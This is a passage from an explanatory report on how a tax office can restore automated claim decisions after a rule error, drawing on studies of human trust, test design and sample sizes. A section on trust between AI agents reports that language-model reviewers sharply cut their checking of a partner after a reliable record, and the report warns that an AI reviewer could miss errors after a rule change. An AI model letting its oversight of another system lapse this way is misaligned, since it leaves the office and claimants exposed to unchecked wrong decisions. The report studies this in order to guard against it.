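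A larger test can sometimes shorten the total wait, even though it takes longer to run. At 40 claims a day, 969 checks take 24 days and 149 take four. But software with a 1% error rate fails the 149-check test 78% of the time and then goes back for unnecessary repairs.

### People's trust after an error

Examiners who saw the software approve hundreds of invalid claims may distrust the repaired version even if it tests well. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* cites earlier research showing that a single error by an automated system strongly reduces trust, and that when people had high expectations of the system, trust drops more than it does after a human error. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that five examples of inaccurate confidence were enough to affect users' long-term trust.

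Trust can also recover after a failure. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used an automated car in a driving simulator. Their trust fell at once when the car swerved into the next lane, but it recovered fully during later reliable driving. They watched the road more during the failure and went back to watching less as soon as it ended. The drives lasted about 15 minutes and nobody was in real danger, so trust may take longer to recover in an office that has had to reopen thousands of cases.

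People's stated trust in a system can differ from how they use it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave 80 people an automated aid for judging colours. For half of them its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, and for the others it fell from 100% to 50%. Stated trust did not change measurably in either group, but the groups diverged in how often people changed their answer to match the aid's, in line with its accuracy. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, where people report a new belief about an AI system but keep relying on it as before. The office should therefore watch what examiners do with correct and incorrect drafts, since a survey could miss a change in reliance or suggest one that hasn't happened.

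Explanations can repair trust without making it more accurate. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), an experiment with 38 people, trust scores after a breach recovered to 7.89 when the robot explained itself and to 6.21 when it didn't. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) cites an older finding that explaining why an automated aid might err prevented a rise in distrust but also increased unwarranted reliance on the aid.

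In the puzzle experiment, people who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for those who saw explanations. But they also accepted fewer of its correct answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2%, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Probabilities made people more sceptical of correct and wrong answers alike, which is useful only if the software errs often enough.

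A published error rate may also raise trust without helping people tell one system from another. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned an aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more, whether the rate was high or low. That may have been reasonable, because the researchers kept the aid's overall reliability the same at both rates. The tax office should give examiners separate rates for each group of claims, based only on checks made under the new rule.

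The office should also announce the new version. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a model after an update made it worse. It also cites research in which a simple update notice helped rebuild trust after a failure. A useful notice would say that the cap was wrong, which claims it affected, and what the software may now decide.

### Trust between AI agents

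Some offices will use one AI system to check another, so how much the checker trusts the other system matters too. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this kind of trust with a cooperative game. Four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each can see only its own puzzle. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if no agent submits a password, a random agent dies. One language model ran three of the agents, while Chen controlled how often the fourth was right.

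Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. These are the average numbers of checks per game:

| Model | Without memory | With memory of a reliable partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

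The first four models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. When the partner failed, they checked more again, and their checking fell more slowly than with a partner that never failed. Two failures in a row had a longer effect than two spread apart. Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after back-to-back failures, compared with 24% when the failures were further apart. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the culprit even after a single failure, while the two Claude models checked the whole team more.

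More checking did not make the agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest survival rate, and 99% of its deaths occurred in games where nobody submitted a password. That result depends on the game's penalty for delay. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and Chen ran only 5 to 10 sequences of games for each condition with a memory.

The drop in checking is the bigger concern for the tax office. After seeing months of correct decisions, an AI reviewer might be checking very few claims when the cap changes and the good record no longer applies. Ordinary software should therefore set the number of checks and raise it whenever a rule change takes effect.

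### How restoration goes wrong

Easy test cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the office checks 236 new-year claims for about 4,000, the software makes the same comparison with the cap 236 times. Claims for 3,000 and 3,001, late claims, and claims with unclear receipts test the software much harder. The sample-size formulas assume independent checks, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that this can be far too optimistic. In the paper's cautious calculation without this assumption, confidence rises with failure-free tests at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run could also mean that the tests kept repeating one easy case.

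If an examiner approves everything, the software's record will look perfect even when it makes mistakes. The second step therefore includes 20 planted errors, a check that Weber and Taneja also recommend. If examiners catch all 20, the office can be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of similar errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or examiners will learn to spot the tests.

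Repeated testing makes it more likely that software will pass by chance. Suppose the software fails, the developers make a small change that has no effect, and the office tests it again on new claims. Software with a 2% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing each time, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The office should require an explanation of each failure and a stricter test after several attempts. Shajari also suggests a waiting period between changes in permission, which keeps a system near the limit from gaining and losing permissions every few weeks.

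The rule may change again before the office has finished restoring permissions. Suppose the legislature lowers the cap to 2,500 while the software is making limited automatic decisions. The office must replace the version it checked, but it can reuse the examiners' answers for new-year claims above 3,000 or up to 2,500, because the right decision on those claims is the same as before. It can run the new version on the claims already checked in those ranges and compare its decisions with the recorded answers. If the developers used those claims to fix the software, the office needs fresh ones. Claims above 2,500 and up to 3,000 go back to shadow mode, and their count of checked claims restarts at zero.
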